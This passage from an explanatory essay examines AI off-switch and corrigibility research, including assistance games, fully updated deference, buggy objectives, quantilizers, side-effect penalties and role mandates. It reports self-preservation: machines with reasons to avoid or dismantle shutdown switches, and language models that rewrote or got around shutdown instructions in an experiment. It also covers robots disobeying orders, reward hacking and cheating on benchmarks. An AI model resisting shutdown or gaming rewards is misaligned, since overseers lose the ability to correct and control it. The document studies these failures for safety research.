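where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Alice allows a booking worth 10 only 73% of the time, but one worth 50 more than 99% of the time. Under the assistant's original belief, she errs in about 14% of cases, mostly when little depends on her answer. Waiting is then worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made the same share of mistakes at all stakes.

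They also derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

σ²k − |μ|c

where k measures how strongly the person's permission depends on U, and c is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. If the person decides by tossing a coin, k is zero and waiting can't help.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, although the formula might seem to suggest making it extremely uncertain, with a large σ². Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

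Some disobedience is also good for people. A car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that models them correctly can do better by acting on their inferred preferences than by following every order. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Russell co-wrote the paper, so his group knew that a machine of this kind will sometimes disobey.

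### When the machine has finished learning

Once an assistant has learned that U lies between 5 and 15, it gains nothing by waiting for Alice, even if she never errs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the general problem "fully updated deference". A machine defers because it still has something to learn from people, so it loses its reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

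The problem can arise before the learning is complete. Suppose a powerful machine is considering three very different accounts of what people want, and estimates its options as follows:

| Option | Expected value to people |
|---|---|
| Act now on its best guess | 40 |
| Let people switch it off and manage without it | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which account is right, then act | 90 |

If it had only the first two options, it would let people switch it off, as Russell intends. But staying on to keep observing is worth more, so it has a reason to avoid the switch. Alice's assistant faces the same choice if it can learn U from her diary. If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 15.4, while disabling the switch and reading the diary is worth 18.

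Defenders of objective uncertainty reply that if the estimate of 90 is correct, people are better off when the machine stays on. The danger comes from a machine that expects to learn the right answer but won't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a machine that is meant to serve human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour. It would learn that by watching people, but it would never discover that they don't want the paperclips.

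The defenders can rightly blame a bad prior rather than too much learning, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake like this one. Designers have little need for the switch unless they doubt that the machine will learn the right answer, and in that case they can't count on its uncertainty to keep the switch working. Uncertainty is more useful as a temporary protection, while the machine still has a lot to learn from people and its estimates reflect that.

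### When the machine's model is wrong

A programming error can remove the protection even while the machine is still uncertain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus in this formula.

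The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ = 1, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can't make up the loss. Offering the machine a chance to shut down halfway doesn't help, because it values shutting down at 0. It is uncertain about θ and learns correctly from the person, but it applies what it learns to the wrong formula. Samuel's checkers program had a similar weakness, since it would have learned to give its pieces away if he had reversed one sign.

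Carey then considers a machine with a separate rule that shuts it down on command. The person first recommends the safe action. A working machine takes it and earns 1, while a faulty one starts on the risky action and the person shuts it down. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the shutdown rule fails if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where nobody can give the command.

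A designer might try to remove the motive for avoiding the command by rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working machine shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches the expected reward for continuing, the machine gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. But then a tiny benefit could change its behaviour, and it might dismantle the switch for its parts. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, which would still work if the rest of the program contained serious errors. He thinks this is feasible but does not solve the problem of giving the machine a reason to leave the module alone.

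Carey chose the size of the loss and the error rate, so his numbers aren't evidence of how likely such failures are. But they show that someone who doubts the code can't rely on the off-switch theorem, which assumes the code is correct.

The machine can also be wrong because its model leaves out something people care about. Suppose a taxi offers three routes, taking 30 minutes for €10, 40 minutes for €15 or 50 minutes for €20. The passenger picks the 40-minute route because it runs along the sea. If the taxi's model contains only time and price, no combination of weights makes that route the best. Anyone who dislikes delay and expense would take the first, and anyone who likes both would take the third. The taxi therefore treats the passenger's choice as a mistake and takes another route.

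In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models contained irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still learned to do better than robots that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure which features matter are therefore better off including too many, although this doesn't help with features nobody has thought of.

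Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect that its model was missing something. The robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A robot with a good model nearly always would. If the check failed too often, the robot kept obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. Carey points out that the test can miss other faults. A machine that treats "shut down" and "pause" as the same order would correctly predict that people give that order, pass the test, and then pause every time someone wanted it to shut down.

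Even a model with no errors can start from too strong a belief. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, nobody can correct the ordinary robot in time if it initially gives the right shape a probability below one third. The robot that reads moves as signals avoids this problem.

But the signal-reading robot relies on people signalling. Suppose people want shape A 25% of the time and shape B 75% of the time, and never think about what the robot will infer from their moves. The ordinary robot always builds B and is wrong 25% of the time. The signal-reading robot builds A whenever a person puts the first block at the side. Half of the people who want B do this, so the robot is wrong 37.5% of the time. However, a person who learns how the signal-reading robot interprets moves can always get the shape they want.

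### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the basic off-switch game, Alice knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the person and the machine different pieces of information. In one of their examples, a person wants help deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

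| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from its question. The person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and refuses if the version is 1.0. The value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best available policy, then, the machine acts without asking the person half the time, even though its only aim is to help and the person makes no mistakes.

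The machine could solve this by telling the person which code it has. The person could then allow only the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also construct games in which a machine limited to a few different messages goes from always asking to almost never asking when it gains one more. Giving the person more information can have the same effect, because it may make possible a better joint plan that requires the machine to act alone sometimes.

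These results assume that both sides know the game and share its payoff. People watching from outside could not tell whether a machine had bypassed them because it knew the code was harmless or because its reward formula contained an error. They may therefore prefer the lower payoff of 1 with a switch that always works. For a machine that knows far more than it could explain, the gap between the two payoffs could be much larger.

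### Putting the off switch first

Designers could also give shutdown orders priority over everything else. Benavoli and colleagues do this with lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and uses task performance only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading a shutdown.

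Benavoli and colleagues connect this to an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave the models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before they could finish. Some models rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction to continue. Most models were more likely to resist when they were told to allow shutdown in the system prompt, where developers put instructions meant to outrank the user's, than when the same text was in the user's message. So an instruction's official rank doesn't guarantee that a trained model will give it priority.

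The ranking also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If the machine applies it to probabilities, it will give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of accidental disobedience by one in a billion. The designers must also decide who may give the order, or the machine will have to obey a toddler who presses the off switch. And they must define evasion well enough to cover a machine that keeps people from reaching the switch.

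### What the machine still takes as fixed

Russell's principles give the machine one permanent objective, to satisfy human preferences. Spizzirri argues that assistance games belong with fixed reward functions and written constitutions, because all of them optimise towards a fixed representation of value. Russell can reply that this objective directs the machine to whatever people want without listing it, so it still applies when their preferences change. But designers also have to specify how behaviour reveals preferences, and the machine takes that specification as known.

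Suppose Alice orders cake three days in a row. The machine assumes that people who are happy eating cake order it 90% of the time and that people who want to give it up order it 20% of the time. If it started with equal odds, it now assigns a 99% probability to her being happy eating cake. If people who want to give up cake in fact order it 90% of the time, her orders are no evidence either way, but the machine will still become more certain with each one. Spizzirri observes that a choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and that the record of the choice looks the same in each case. Asking Alice would help, but the machine would then need a rule for what to infer when her answers conflict with her orders.

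She may also have no preference for the machine to find. Suppose she has to choose between a blunt answer and a tactful one and can't rank them. If she were merely indifferent, a small improvement to the blunt answer would make her prefer it, but it may leave her undecided. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people forced to choose between such options look irrational to a machine, because they may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A machine that counts these reversals as mistakes will raise its estimate of e and become less likely to defer to her.

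Developers could let people answer "I can't compare these". The machine would then have an accurate record of the person's judgement, but it would still sometimes have to act. Spizzirri raises the same problem with methods that keep several objectives separate. These methods can keep a set of options that no other option beats on every objective, but picking one requires a weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision.

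People's preferences also change, but the basic assistance game draws θ only once. Suppose Alice values the nearest hotel at 10 today and would value it at 40 after a month of flattering descriptions. A machine that counts whatever she ends up wanting has an incentive to persuade her. Russell himself makes this complaint about social media. A machine that counts only her present preferences would ignore anything she learned during the month. Spizzirri describes an assistant whose users trust it so much that they agree to things they would once have refused. They consent in the ordinary sense, but the assistant produced the trust that led them to agree.

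When a machine serves more than one person, learning everyone's preferences doesn't settle what it should do. Suppose two passengers share a taxi. Ann assigns 4 to driving fast and 0 to driving carefully, and Ben assigns 0 to fast and 3 to careful. Driving fast has the higher total, 4 to 3. But a utility function has no natural unit, so doubling all of Ben's numbers would describe his choices equally well, and driving carefully would then have the higher total, 6 to 4. The machine can't learn which scale to use by observing Ben alone. Somebody has to decide how to compare the two passengers, and that decision becomes part of the machine's design.

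Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes dangerous when it stops changing in response to what it governs. In an assistance game, the machine keeps revising its estimate of θ but not its rules for interpreting people. Spizzirri would prefer machines whose values keep developing through interaction, and accepts that nobody knows whether this can work. Such a machine might escape its designers' mistakes, but the designers would be less able to predict what it would come to value. For a machine with a narrow job, it may be safer to keep the flawed objective and limit how hard the machine pursues it.

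### Sampling from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed one alternative to a maximiser, the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the better actions of a source people already trust. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a machine has to make money on the stock market, and its objective doesn't mention the danger of causing a crash. The trusted source in this case could be a human trader.

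Let γ(a) be the probability that the trader would choose plan a, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which can't be negative. The quantilizer ranks the plans by the stated objective and keeps the best ones, until their combined probability under γ is q. It then samples from those in their original proportions, so each plan it keeps now has probability γ(a)/q. Its expected harm therefore satisfies

Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a)

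where the sum on the left covers only the plans it keeps and the sum on the right covers them all. The quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much expected harm as the trader, even if the objective ranks the worst plans highest.

Suppose profits from the trader's ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one plan in a million would make a fortune by crashing the market. A maximiser would certainly choose such a plan.

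| Share of plans kept (q) | Average profit from ordinary plans | Greatest chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the trader) | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 1,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first step, and after that the risk grows much faster than the profit. The machine needs no prior over human preferences, so a mistake like the one in Carey's example would do limited damage. Copying a trader who never dismantles off switches also makes the machine unlikely to dismantle one.

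Developers of language models already use something similar. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each answer has n chances to appear, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before. With n = 100, this limit is the same as with q = 0.01. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, stronger selection first improves the true quality of the answers and then reduces it. The paper proposes stopping near the point where true quality peaks, but to find that point, a developer needs some evidence of true quality besides the reward model's scores.

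*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer unlike those the model usually gives. The reward model is least reliable on unusual answers, so a high score for one may well be an error. The penalty will also lower the score of an answer that is unusual because it is exceptionally good.

All these methods assume that the original source is safe. If traders often commit fraud, the quantilizer may commit it up to 1/q times as often. The limit also applies only to what is sampled. A machine that makes ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of choices 10¹⁰ times as likely, so it should sample whole plans. A plan that is harmless when one trader follows it may do harm when a million copies of the machine follow it. If only one human plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a trillion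 to find it reliably, and the guarantee would then be worthless.

### Penalties for side effects

A different approach lets the machine pursue its task but penalises it for changing what else it could achieve. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls his version attainable utility preservation. In a simple form, an action's score is

task reward − λ × average change in what the machine could achieve on other goals

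where λ sets the size of the penalty and the machine measures the change against doing nothing.

Suppose a factory robot earns a reward of 10 by taking a short cut that spills paint, or 9 by going around. The spill reduces what it could later achieve on three other goals by 6, 1 and 0, an average of 2.3. Going around uses a little battery power, which reduces what it could achieve on those goals by an average of 0.1.

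| λ | Score for spilling | Score for going around | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 9.0 | Spill the paint |
| 1 | 7.7 | 8.9 | Go around |
| 100 | −223 | −1 | Do nothing, which scores 0 |

Turner found that the method worked in small grid worlds even when a computer generated the other goals at random. Spilling paint on the floor interferes with many possible goals, so it will probably interfere with some of the random ones, and nobody had to tell the robot that a spill is bad. Turner then extended the method to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules.

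The penalty helps with the problem that worried Carey, because it makes an error in the objective easier to repair. If the robot keeps its ability to do other things, its designers can correct the objective and still get what they wanted. The robot would also be penalized for disabling its off switch, since a machine that nobody can stop can achieve more. This matters because Turner also proves that, in a range of situations, avoiding deactivation is optimal for most reward functions. The theorem supports Russell's expectation that machines with fixed objectives will resist being switched off, although it concerns ideal decision makers. Turner extends it to other kinds of decision maker, but the extension still doesn't establish what any particular trained system will do.

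The method is closely related to objective uncertainty. Turner shows that designers can treat avoiding side effects as an assistance game in which the person reveals the objective only later. Until then, the machine does best by staying able to serve many plausible objectives.

However, the penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it would also penalize a machine for eradicating malaria, which would greatly change what it and everyone else could achieve. Designers have to choose λ, the other goals and what "doing nothing" means, which is hard when the machine is already in the middle of a task. For example, an autopilot that does nothing during a landing has a very large effect. The penalty also measures changes in the machine's own abilities, so it may be small if the machine tells a patient's secret to their employer. Turner doesn't present the method as a reliable way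 to stop machines from seeking power.

### Written principles and roles

Designers can prohibit a model from telling secrets by writing the rule down. In Constitutional AI, a training method for language models, they state principles in ordinary language and train the model to produce answers that follow them. The model doesn't have to infer from a patient's behaviour that medical records are private, and the principles can protect people the user would ignore. They can also cover cases that nobody listed, because a language model can interpret "private" in an unfamiliar situation.

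Principles can conflict, and stating them doesn't settle which should take priority. Spizzirri says that "Be helpful and harmless" states such a conflict without resolving it. A content moderator told to protect free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy still has to decide which to compromise on in a particular post. A model can make that judgement, but its behaviour then depends on something the designers trained into it and did not write down. Words can also become ambiguous as machines improve. "Be transparent" once seemed to require only a clear explanation, but a model may now give a clear explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. Giving a model a principle also doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. In CheatBench, "Don't cheat!" nearly eliminated cheating in some models but only moderately reduced it in others.

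Norms attached to a role reduce how much an assistant needs to know about a person's values. A travel agent doesn't need to know everything a client values, because the role already comes with rules: the agent may book within a budget, must ask before exceeding it and may not cancel the client's meetings. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, develops a theory of assistants that act under a mandate, which is an authorisation that the person they serve can revoke. The theory distinguishes this person from the owner, who runs the assistant and can shut it down.

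This partly answers the objection about conflicting preferences, because the assistant no longer has to maximise anyone's total satisfaction. But it must know who holds the mandate and what the mandate covers, and still use judgement within those limits. Ferreira describes an assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The work warning comes first, unless the messages say a child is on the way to hospital. The signals alone don't determine this order, so the assistant must know something about what matters to the user. The theory has no experimental support, and a role written for a human agent may not cover one that can contact a million hotels at once.

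Role norms can still help where objective uncertainty fails. Suppose Alice errs 40% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 18 − 26 × 0.4 = 7.6, while booking at once is worth 10, so an assistant that relied on its own estimate would book at once. If the assistant works properly, a rule that it must always ask loses 2.4 per booking. Now suppose that, with probability f, the assistant is faulty and every booking it proposes would leave Alice 50 worse off. If it had to ask, she would still stop 60% of these bookings, avoiding an average loss of 30 per booking. The rule is therefore worth having if 30f > 2.4 × (1 − f), or when f is above about 7%. The designer has to estimate f because a faulty assistant wouldn't detect its own fault.
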